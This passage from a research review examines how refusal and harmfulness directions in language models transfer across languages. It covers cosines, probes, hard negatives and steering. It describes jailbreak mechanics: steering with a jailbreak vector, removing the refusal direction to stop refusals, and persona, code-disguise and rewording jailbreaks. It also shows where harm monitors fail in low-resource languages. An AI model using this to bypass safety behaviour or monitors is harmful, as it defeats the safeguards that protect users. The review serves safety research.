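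Schut and colleagues tested this kind of sum on facts. They blended the English and Dutch activations for "the capital of Canada" in different proportions. Accuracy changed little, and the blend mainly affected which language the model answered in. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, treated the gap between a language and English as a constant offset. They fitted one vector that brought non-English activations as close as possible to their English counterparts, then added it at a single layer. On maths problems in ten languages, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 19.6% to 22.8%, while translating the problems with Google Translate raised it to 25.0%. A constant shift therefore achieves about 60% of the gain from translation, so the sum is a fair but incomplete approximation.

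The language part and the concept part can also overlap. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) describes adding a vector for the output language and a vector for jailbroken behaviour to Qwen2.5-32B at the same time. The combination did worse than the language vector alone only in German and Russian, the languages whose vectors were most similar to the jailbreak vector in the late layers.

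### Four sets of measurements

If all languages share the same harm or refusal direction, vectors extracted separately from each language should be nearly parallel. Four studies have measured the angles between these vectors, with very different results.

| Study | Model and layer | Harmless prompts | Cosine with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, near layer 12 | Translations of the English set | High, shown only as heat maps |
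| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B, layer 11 | A matched twin for each harmful prompt, translated | 0.90 for five Indian languages |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B, layer 30 | Translations of the English set | Near-parallel for Belarusian, −0.01 for Bashkir |
| Oppong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, layer 16 | Separate datasets for English and the African languages | −0.15 to 0.14, except 0.46 for Swahili in Llama |

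Wang and colleagues compared the refusal direction from one language with the difference in means from another language at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the similarity peaked near layer 12, which is about where they had extracted the refusal direction. Vectors from the same layer tend to resemble each other more than vectors from distant layers, so the location of the peak is weak evidence that languages are closest there, although its height does suggest that the directions are similar. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions with roughly parallel arrows for each language, but they describe the arrows as illustrative in a footnote.

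Kompella and Mahajan found that the harm directions of the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with English. These values varied by only about 0.01 when they recomputed them from random resamples of the prompt pairs.

Ivanova used the same procedure as Wang and colleagues on a larger Qwen model and found that only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. The Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially. Wang and colleagues, however, had described the Yoruba direction as approximately parallel to the English one in three other models.

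### LoDNA and the retained component

Oppong and colleagues built a dataset called LoDNA to study Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a responsible model should decline, and native speakers corrected the results to make the literal version. The same speakers then wrote a localised version of each prompt in more natural, culturally familiar language. The changes could be small, as in one Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, where the literal version uses "bandia" for "fake" and the localised one uses "feki".

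For each language, including English, they computed a difference in means at the final token, using safe prompts in the same language. Besides the cosine, they report how much of the English vector the other language's vector recovers, which they call the signed retained component:

retained = 100 × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100% means harmful and safe prompts differ as much along the English direction in language L as they do in English. Zero means they don't differ along that direction, and a negative value means harmful prompts score lower than safe ones. The cosines and retained components for the literal prompts were as follows.

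| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 (2.1%) | −0.15 (−7.4%) | −0.04 (−1.2%) |
| Hausa | −0.02 (−0.6%) | −0.03 (−1.6%) | 0.03 (1.0%) |
| Swahili | −0.15 (−7.4%) | 0.46 (27.3%) | −0.02 (−1.1%) |
| Twi | 0.08 (3.7%) | 0.12 (5.8%) | 0.14 (8.6%) |

The retained component combines angle and length, since the formula is equivalent to

retained = 100 × cosine × (length of r_L / length of r_en)

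Swahili in Llama retains 27.3% at a cosine of 0.463, so its vector is about 0.59 times as long as the English one. A vector of that length parallel to English would have retained 59%. The Indian languages in Sarvam-30B have similarly short vectors, 22 to 25 long against 37.4 for English, or 0.59 to 0.67 times as long. At a cosine of 0.90 they would retain between 53% and 60%. The same calculation for the other eleven combinations of model and African language gives length ratios between 0.28 and 0.60. The models' activations therefore differ sizeably between harmful and safe prompts in these languages, but almost none of that difference lies along the English direction.

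Oppong and colleagues also compared the literal and localised vectors within each language and found cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. They interpret this as evidence that the model represents the two versions as having much the same meaning. That may be true, but high cosines are likely anyway because both vectors start from the same safe average. Suppose the literal average lies 10 units from the safe average, and the localised average lies 2 units from the literal one, in a direction perpendicular to the literal vector. The cosine between the two vectors is then 10/√104, or 0.98, even if those 2 units reflect a large difference in meaning. Their retained components are more informative. Localising the prompts changed the share of the English direction they recovered by no more than about 3 percentage points in any model, so cultural phrasing explains little of the gap with English.

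### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of layer can't account for most of the difference. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, only four layers after the peak that Wang and colleagues found. In Qwen2.5-7B, layer 16 falls inside the band where Wang and colleagues saw the highest similarity, yet the cosines for the African languages were between −0.04 and 0.14. Layer may matter more for Ivanova's results. Her Bashkir direction aligned best with English around layers 35 to 40, and her Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25, so a comparison at layer 30 understates how well each can align with English.

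The token position a direction is extracted from affects what it represents. Kompella and Mahajan built their harm direction from the prompt and a separate refusal direction from the point where the model gives its verdict. The two were nearly perpendicular at layer 11 in every language. Their 0.90 therefore shows that the model registers harm in a similar way across languages. Wang et al. and Ivanova measured something nearer to the decision to refuse, which could differ between languages even if harm detection did not.

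The source of the safe prompts is probably a larger problem. Oppong and colleagues took the English safe prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of English–Twi parallel text, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset. Their harmful prompts were all questions from Do-Not-Answer. The subtraction therefore picks up differences in topic, format and style as well as harm, and these differences vary by language. Suppose each vector is the sum of a harm part, identical in both languages, and a dataset part that is unrelated between them. If the dataset part is three times as long as the harm part, the cosine between the two vectors is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so they would look almost perpendicular even though the languages share exactly the same harm direction.

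The Twi results fit this explanation. Twi is the only one of the four languages with positive cosines in all three models, and it has the highest cosines in Mistral and Qwen. The models do not seem to understand Twi especially well. For example, Qwen2.5 responded to one Twi prompt in French and said the question appeared to be in Wolof. Twi differs from the other three languages in that its safe sentences came from a different kind of source.

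Translated prompts can instead raise the cosine between languages. Wang and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different English collections, and any difference in style between the two sets may survive translation into every language. Their vectors may look parallel partly for that reason. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a similar effect in a speech model, where about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from using recordings of the same speakers for both. Kompella and Mahajan reduce this risk by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless twin on a similar topic.

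The speech study also shows why a cosine needs a baseline. An anger direction built from half of the speakers had a cosine of only 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half. The cosine of 0.60 between anger and surprise was therefore close to the highest value one could expect. A similar split for Hausa or Bashkir would show whether a cosine near zero means that the direction is different or that the prompts didn't give a reliable estimate of it.

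That matters most for Ivanova's results, because the refusal-score filter probably left her few Bashkir or Tajik prompts, and noise from a small sample pulls cosines towards zero. Kompella and Mahajan got high cosines without filtering, so parallel directions can be found without it. Oppong and colleagues did not filter either, and their models gave standard refusals about 1% of the time in the four languages, so their vectors come from harmful prompts that the models mostly did not refuse.

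Real differences between languages and models remain after all this. Ivanova translated the same harmless prompts into every language, and the Belarusian direction was still parallel while the Bashkir one was not. With the same prompts, Swahili had a cosine of 0.46 in Llama and −0.15 in Mistral, and native speakers judged Llama's safety behaviour in Swahili to be comparatively good. A model's proficiency in a language seems to matter more than how much text exists in that language. Bengali makes up a small share of the web, but Sarvam's developers trained the model for it, and the Bengali harm direction in Sarvam is close to the English one.

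A language with little training data may still share a direction with other languages, as results on sentiment suggest. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports cosines of 0.94 in Qwen-3 and 0.97 in Llama-3.2 between the Javanese sentiment direction and a pooled multilingual one. Pooling inflates these figures somewhat, since even five perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.45 with their average, but it cannot explain values this high. Sentiment may transfer more easily than refusal because ordinary text in every language contains praise and complaint, whereas models learn to refuse mostly in English.

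Recomputing the angles for Swahili and Amharic in Llama and Qwen would settle much of the argument. Aziz and colleagues have parallel harmful and harmless prompts in both languages, so researchers could do this without mixing datasets.

### Grammar probes and typological distance

A different explanation is that directions transfer poorly between languages whose structures differ. Linguists measure structural difference as typological distance, a score based on features such as word order. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested this explanation using subject-verb agreement. He trained a probe for each of 17 languages that have such agreement, using the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B, to tell correct sentences from copies with an agreement error. He then applied each probe to the other 16 languages, which gave 272 ordered pairs.

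Probes transferred less well between more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But the Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic probes were no better than guessing even in their own languages, so they could not be expected to transfer. These four languages were also among the five most distant in the sample. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.47 (95% interval −0.77 to +0.18), and distance explained 22% of the variation in transfer instead of 43%.

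Failed probes may not explain the whole drop, because removing distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation even when every probe works. Rahbar concludes that his sample can't separate the two effects. Refusal directions have a similar problem, since those that fail to transfer often come from languages in which the model rarely refuses.

Family relationships don't predict the refusal results very well either. The Chinese and Thai directions transfer even though those languages are unrelated to English, while the direction for Tajik, a distant relative of English, mostly doesn't. Distance seems to matter more for vectors that represent the language itself. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) finds that these vectors cluster by family, with separate Romance, Germanic and Slavic groups. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), steering with a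 language's own vector gave an average score of 65.9, compared with 63.6 for the nearest language's vector and 62.1 for the farthest's. Random vectors scored 62.4, so using a near neighbour's vector helps only slightly.

### Similar angles, different effects

Even a reliable cosine would be a poor guide to what happens when researchers intervene, partly because two languages' vectors have a single cosine, while transfer often depends on which language the vector comes from. *PRISM* (2026) tested models that call external tools and found that Spanish and Portuguese had the most similar vectors of any pair, with cosines from 0.83 to 0.95. In Qwen, the Spanish vector shifted behaviour in Portuguese by 87 percentage points, but the Portuguese vector shifted behaviour in Spanish by only 62. Some less similar pairs, such as Hindi and Chinese, also transferred strongly.

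Rahbar's steering experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding one language's grammar direction while the model read another strengthened its preference for correct sentences more than adding a random vector did, and this held on average for all 17 source languages. The size of the benefit did not reliably change with distance. A standard test that treated the 272 language pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006, but the pairs come from only 17 languages, and a test that accounted for this gave p = 0.155.

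The mismatch is clearest for refusal, since removing the English direction works in Bashkir despite the near-zero cosine. Language C in the two-dimensional example shows how this is possible. C's direction is perpendicular to the English one, but a few of its prompts cross the refusal cut-off on the first axis by chance. Removing the English direction stops all of those refusals, and removing C's own direction stops none. The angle compares averages over whole sets of prompts, whereas the effect of an intervention depends on what later layers use.

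The English direction can also detect harmful prompts well in a language where its cosine with that language's own direction is small. Suppose harmful prompts in some language score 2 units higher than harmless ones along the English direction and differ from them by 9.8 units perpendicular to it. The cosine is only 0.2. If scores along the English direction have a standard deviation of 1, its AUROC is still 0.92, because the perpendicular difference does not affect the score. Aziz and colleagues found that a direction from well-resourced languages does detect harm in Amharic and Swahili, even though the cosines there are near zero.

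## Whether the English harmfulness direction still separates harmful from harmless prompts

Models with a nearly universal refusal direction still answer many harmful prompts outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful and harmless prompts lying too close together in other languages, which weakens the refusal signal. Aziz and colleagues argue instead that the model usually distinguishes the two kinds of prompt but fails to act on the difference. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless prompts Aziz and colleagues used were too easy to tell from the harmful ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measured separation and which harmless prompts it used.

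### Silhouette scores

Wang and colleagues plotted activations at the layer where they had extracted the refusal direction. In English, harmful and harmless prompts formed distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters were closer together, most visibly in Llama-3.1-8B, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between them. They then computed the average difference in activations between answered and refused harmful prompts. Adding this difference to the activations of refused prompts made the models answer 20% to 70% of them, and subtracting it from those of answered prompts made the models refuse nearly all of them. Where a prompt falls between the clusters therefore affects whether the models refuse it, but the experiment doesn't show why a given prompt ends up in the middle.

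They measured the clustering with silhouette scores. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to prompts of the same kind and b its average distance to prompts of the other kind. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The reported score is the average over all prompts. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and is 0 when prompts are no closer to their own cluster than to the other.

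| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.196 | 0.288 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.283 | 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score in all three models, as the explanation predicts, but the other languages fit it poorly. Llama answers most of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and very few in German, yet Yoruba has the better score. Yoruba also beats German, Thai and Chinese in Qwen, and comes last only in Gemma. Wang and colleagues attribute the anomaly to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact cluster. When prompts within a cluster are close together, the score can be moderate even though the two clusters are near each other. That may be right, but then the silhouette score is a poor measure of the weak separation that they think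 causes the jailbreaks.

Ivanova found a clearer pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, where the scores and the model's refusal rates fall in almost the same order across languages. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046, and only Tajik and Bashkir swap places when ranked by refusal rate. But these scores come from one layer of one model, and the Bashkir and Tajik directions align best with English at other layers. The Yoruba score is also less than a third of what Wang and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen model, so the choice of model and layer can matter as much as the language.

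A direction can still separate harmful from harmless prompts when the silhouette score is low. Suppose the two groups differ by 4 units on average along one axis and vary with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis, as the English prompts did in the two-dimensional example. The silhouette score falls from about 0.25 with 10 axes to about 0.04 with 100, close to the Bashkir figure, because most of the distance between any two prompts then comes from axes unrelated to harm. The AUROC along the axis that separates the groups is 0.998 in both cases.

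### Scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues measured separation along their pooled high-resource direction, not the English one. They took it from layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each of 23 languages. Thirteen of these languages, seven medium-resource and six low-resource, had not contributed to the direction.

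Most of the AUROCs were above 0.85, and even the weakest were far above 0.5. The models' refusals fell much further. This table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused in each tier:

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

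The result does not depend on Yoruba, since the low-resource average is still 43.9% without it. The most striking case is Qwen in Amharic, where it refuses 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. Its refusals therefore don't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its activations still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones much more often than chance.

The refusal rates for low-resource languages are, if anything, too high. Human annotators checked 600 of the replies and disagreed with the automatic judge on 45. In 32 of those, the judge recorded a refusal and the annotator recorded an answer. The AUROCs don't depend on the judge, because their labels come from the dataset.

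At an AUROC of 0.85, a threshold with equal error rates for both groups would catch only 77% of harmful prompts and would wrongly flag 23% of harmless ones, assuming the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal spread. The claim that the direction works "nearly as well" in low-resource languages is therefore more accurate for the languages with higher AUROCs than for those with lower ones. The claim also concerns only how prompts are ranked, and the scores themselves shift downward.

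The paper's conclusion became more cautious between versions. The first version states that the harmfulness representation is present and that only the calibration of the safety decision fails to transfer. The latest claims only that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures, and it describes the finding as a mismatch between representation and behaviour within one benchmark. The original claim requires the model to represent harm in Amharic about as well as in English. The narrower claim is much easier to defend because it requires only that harmful prompts score reliably higher than harmless ones in languages where the model mostly answers the harmful prompts.

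Because machine translation is a concern, Aziz and colleagues also tested two datasets with more human input. Native speakers translated MultiJail's harmful prompts from English into nine other languages, and wrote or edited IndoSafety's harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts classified correctly. The best Gemma classifier reached 93% on MultiJail. On IndoSafety, the best classifiers that had seen one harmful and one harmless example in the target language reached 89% for Qwen, 90% for Gemma and 71% for Llama. But neither dataset included matching harmless prompts, so the harmless prompts were still translated Alpaca instructions.

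### Easy and hard negatives

Alpaca instructions are easy negatives because they differ from harmful requests in topic, vocabulary and length. A probe could use any of these differences to separate the two sets without representing harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an extreme example in English. Every harmful prompt from AdvBench, one of the collections in PolyRefuse, ended in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca instruction ended in punctuation. A classifier using only the final character had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting any probes, but subtler differences in style are harder to remove.

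Hard negatives are harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023), an English test suite that checks whether models refuse too readily, contains 250 of them, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

Balani and Panda compared easy and hard harmless prompts in nine languages besides English. The easy condition took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, while the hard condition took both from *XSTest*. Each condition had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, translated with NLLB-200, a small open translation model. Prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy condition but only 0.53 in the hard one, so the hard condition removes at least one shortcut. For each condition, they trained a logistic regression probe on the English activations at the last prompt token,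 chose the layer where it did best in English, and applied that probe unchanged to the other languages.

The table gives the AUROCs in Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The chrF column measures translation quality, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Language | Tier | chrF | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
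| French | high | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | mid | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | mid | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
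| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, transfer in Qwen is nearly perfect in every language, much as Aziz and colleagues found. With hard negatives, the mean AUROC drops by 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Amharic it falls from 0.977 to 0.561, with a confidence interval that includes chance. The drop grows by factors of about 2.5 and 6.5 over the last two steps between tiers, less than the roughly tenfold increase per tier that Balani and Panda report. The languages seem to form two separate groups rather than a gradient, since six stay above 0.93 in both models and three fall to about 0.80 or below.

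Testing in English would not reveal this problem. The hard-negative probe scored 0.997 in English, and the English-trained probe in Oppong and colleagues' study of African languages was also close to perfect on English prompts.

### What changed between the two conditions

Balani and Panda's description of their hard condition doesn't match *XSTest*, the dataset it draws on. They say that the 200 harmful prompts are safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, and that the 250 harmless prompts are the remaining safe ones. But *XSTest* has only 250 safe prompts in total, and its other 200 are unsafe. The numbers match if they used the unsafe prompts as the harmful class. In that case the experiment is sound and only the description is wrong. The English AUROC of 0.997 also suggests this, since a probe would struggle to separate two sets of safe prompts so cleanly.

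A larger problem is that the two conditions differ in more than their negatives. The harmful prompts change from AdvBench to *XSTest*, and the layer changes from 13 to 23 in Qwen and from 3 to 20 in Aya. Balani and Panda also trained a new probe for each condition, so they tested two directions, each on its own kind of data, rather than one direction on harder prompts. Neither they nor Aziz and colleagues scored hard negatives in Amharic along the usual harmfulness direction.

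English studies suggest that the usual direction would have trouble separating harmful prompts from closely matched harmless ones, but that the safe *XSTest* prompts alone would not cause this trouble. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to AdvBench and Alpaca in 12 small models, then tested whether they separated the safe *XSTest* prompts from three sets of harmful prompts drawn from other sources. The average AUROCs were between 0.975 and 0.998, so the difficulty in the hard condition must come partly from taking both classes from the same test suite.

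In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built pairs of English requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. One might ask for help deploying malware, for example, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. A difference-in-means direction from AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on broad test data, but on the main set of 70 pairs its AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 across five models. (Balani and Panda quote lower figures for this experiment, 0.590 to 0.690.) With the original thresholds, the detectors still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones.

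Classifiers that used only word and character frequencies also got worse on the matched pairs, so part of the problem comes from what the training data lead classifiers to learn. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, they separated harmful from harmless prompts in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the standard direction didn't capture it well.

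A direction extracted from AdvBench and Alpaca responds to dangerous subject matter as well as harmful intent, even in English. It could therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts in the 23-language test even if only its response to subject matter transfers. This weakens the case that the representation of harm is intact in low-resource languages.

### Translation quality and tokens per word

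The drop in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic could also be a translation problem. The prompts in *XSTest* are unusually hard to translate because many depend on an English word with two meanings. For example, "blow up" can mean inflating a balloon or destroying a building. In a language with separate verbs, a good translation removes the ambiguity and makes the harmless prompt easier to recognize as harmless. A bad translation might ask how to make the balloon explode, which is no longer the request that was labeled harmless.

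Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals using chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters. In Qwen, languages with lower chrF had larger AUROC drops, with a correlation of −0.75. Without Amharic, the correlation is −0.46 and no longer statistically significant.

The paper also compares languages with similar chrF. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all score about 68, but their drops in Qwen are 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Mandarin and Swahili, a pair the paper doesn't discuss, both score about 62 in its table, but their drops are 0.035 and 0.204. Average translation quality therefore can't fully explain the drops.

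But chrF isn't well suited to this dataset, because one wrong verb can change whether a request is harmful while altering few characters. The same translation model produced the back-translations, so it could turn a mistaken Telugu verb back into the original English one, hiding the error. Speakers of Telugu, Swahili and Amharic would need to check whether each translated prompt still matches its label.

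The statistical control is also slightly weaker than it appears. Balani and Panda report that, after controlling for chrF, resource tier and AUROC drop have a correlation of 0.695 in Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.709 in Aya (p = 0.032). Those p-values match a simple correlation across nine languages, with no adjustment for controlling for chrF. With the adjustment, the correlations stay the same but the p-values rise to about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline in both models.

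Tokenisation may also explain the drops. Tokenisers split words in some languages into many more pieces, so the model has to assemble the meaning from smaller fragments before the last token. Balani and Panda measured the number of tokens in each translation per word of the English original. In Qwen this ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Languages with more tokens per English word tended to have larger AUROC drops, with correlations of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya, though only the Aya correlation was statistically significant.

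Controlling for both chrF and tokens per word reduced the correlation with resource tier to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was significant. The correlation with tokens per word was also not significant after controlling for chrF and resource tier. Hindi is the main evidence against tokenisation as the only explanation. In Qwen, Hindi uses 5.34 tokens per word, slightly more than Amharic's 5.16, but its AUROC drops by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. The same comparison can't be made in Aya, because Hindi uses far fewer tokens per word there than Amharic (3.93 compared with 8.06).

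Nine languages are too few to separate these causes. The three low-resource languages have little training text, two of them have the lowest chrF scores, and Telugu and Amharic have very high token counts. Aya is only a partial replication because both models received the same translations, so any translation errors would affect both. The experiment gives good evidence that the probe did badly on these Telugu, Swahili and Amharic prompts, but much weaker evidence that resource level was the reason.

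### A failed probe and a missing representation

The English probe scores near chance in Amharic, which makes it unreliable as a monitor there. Balani and Panda conclude that the harmfulness representation itself degrades in low-resource languages, but their experiment can't establish this because they never trained a probe in those languages. Amharic could be like language C in the two-dimensional example, with the information lying along a different direction.

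The type of probe may also have contributed. Logistic regression on 450 examples with 3,584 activation values each can easily rely on features that happen to identify particular English prompts, and the test prompts were translations of those same prompts. A French translation could therefore get the right score because the model represents it much like the English original, even if the probe has learned nothing general about harm. This advantage would shrink in Amharic if the model processes the translations less well, so some of the gap between French and Amharic may reflect how similarly the model represents translations and their originals rather than how well it represents harm. Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on prompts that had not been used in any language to compute the direction.

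Both studies also used activations from only the last token. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) showed in English that this can miss information the model has already computed. Last-token probes in three models caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. In every missed prompt where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe detected it at earlier tokens. Taking the highest score from any token did not solve the problem, because it also flagged every safe *XSTest* prompt. Llorente-Saguer found that directions from the last token and from the maximum over all tokens were about 73 degrees apart, though both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A low AUROC at the last token of an Amharic prompt therefore doesn't rule out a clearer signal at earlier tokens.

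A simple model shows how the findings of both studies can be true. Suppose a dangerous topic raises a prompt's score by 3 units and harmful intent raises it by another 3, with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful AdvBench prompts score 6 units above Alpaca instructions, for an AUROC of nearly 1, and unsafe *XSTest* prompts score 3 units above safe ones, for an AUROC of 0.98. Now suppose that in Amharic the topic still adds 3 units but intent adds only 0.2. The AUROC is then 0.99 with easy negatives and 0.56 with hard ones, close to the 0.977 and 0.561 that Balani and Panda found in Qwen. The model is a simplification, since their study used a different probe for each condition, but it shows that AUROC with easy negatives can stay high even when the score contains almost no information about intent.

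The strong conclusions are incompatible. If the English probe fails because information is really lost, the representation is not intact, and Aziz and colleagues claimed too much in their first version. Their narrower claim holds either way. Qwen refuses 90% of the harmful PolyRefuse prompts in English and 23% in Swahili, although its Swahili activations contain enough information to tell most of those prompts from ordinary instructions. Even a crude signal about dangerous topics would have been enough to refuse many of them. Balani and Panda did not measure refusals, so they can't say how much of the refusal gap, if any, comes from the weaker signal they found. They argue that resetting a threshold with a few examples, which restores some refusals, could work whether the signal is weak or strong.

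A more decisive experiment would use matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts written by native speakers of Amharic or Swahili. Researchers could train one probe on English pairs and another on pairs in the target language, test both on new pairs, and record whether the model refuses each request. If only the target-language probe worked, the model would represent harmfulness along a direction that the English pairs don't reveal. If both probes failed at every token position, the more likely explanation would be that the model had lost this information. If both worked and the model still answered the harmful requests, the problem would be in how the model uses the information.

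## Why a model can register harm and still not refuse

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to register the harm and then decline because of it. Experiments in English show that either step can fail while the other works. So when a model answers a harmful prompt in Amharic or Hindi, the harm signal may be too weak in that language, or it may be strong enough but fail to produce a refusal. Both Aziz and colleagues, and Kompella and Mahajan, argue mainly for the second explanation, but much of their evidence also fits the first.

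### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of mistake, harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, with prompts that it handled correctly. The mistakes separate harmfulness from refusal, which coincide in the other prompts. At the last token of the user's instruction, the harmful prompts that the model answered lay closer to the harmful ones it refused, and the harmless prompts that it refused lay closer to the harmless ones it answered. At the last token of the chat template, prompts instead clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

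They looked at these two tokens because models refused far fewer harmful prompts when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. The model has already read the whole request before it reaches the template tokens, so the decision to refuse seems to form partly while it processes them.

Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which registering harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed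 "Certainly" to "No".

But "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. When a reader pointed this out, Zhao and colleagues agreed that their refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model more likely to produce words that express refusal. The effect can't be tied to English words alone, since removing the direction extracted from English also stops refusals in Thai and Belarusian.

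The task has given mixed results on newer models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test against a random direction of the same length. The paper also found that the angle between the two directions depends heavily on how researchers build them. In GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, the cosine was 0.16 in one comparison and 0.98 in another, at the instruction token, where the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts.

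The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared them at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found them closest around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. For this model, Wang and colleagues used layer 12 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, both in the region where the two directions are closest. This would explain why removing a "harmfulness" direction stops refusals.

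Chua and colleagues also examined successful English jailbreaks. Prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona left the harmfulness score high but lowered the refusal score. Requests disguised as code lowered both. Requests that another model had reworded to sound innocent lowered the harmfulness score but left the refusal score high. The model still answered them, so a high score on the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

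### Lower scores and larger doses

In the simplest case, the model registers harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average along their pooled direction in all three models, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When they added increasing multiples of the direction to Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmful prompts rose in every resource tier, but lower-resource languages needed a larger multiple before refusals peaked.

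In language B of the two-dimensional example, the toy model can register harm and still not refuse. It refuses when a prompt scores above 2, and harmful prompts average 4 in English but only 1.5 in B. The table shows the share of prompts it refuses as the dose increases.

| Units added | English, harmful | English, harmless | B, harmful | B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 31% | 0.1% |
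| 1 | 99.9% | 16% | 69% | 2% |
| 1.75 | nearly 100% | 40% | 89% | 11% |
| 2.5 | nearly 100% | 69% | 98% | 31% |

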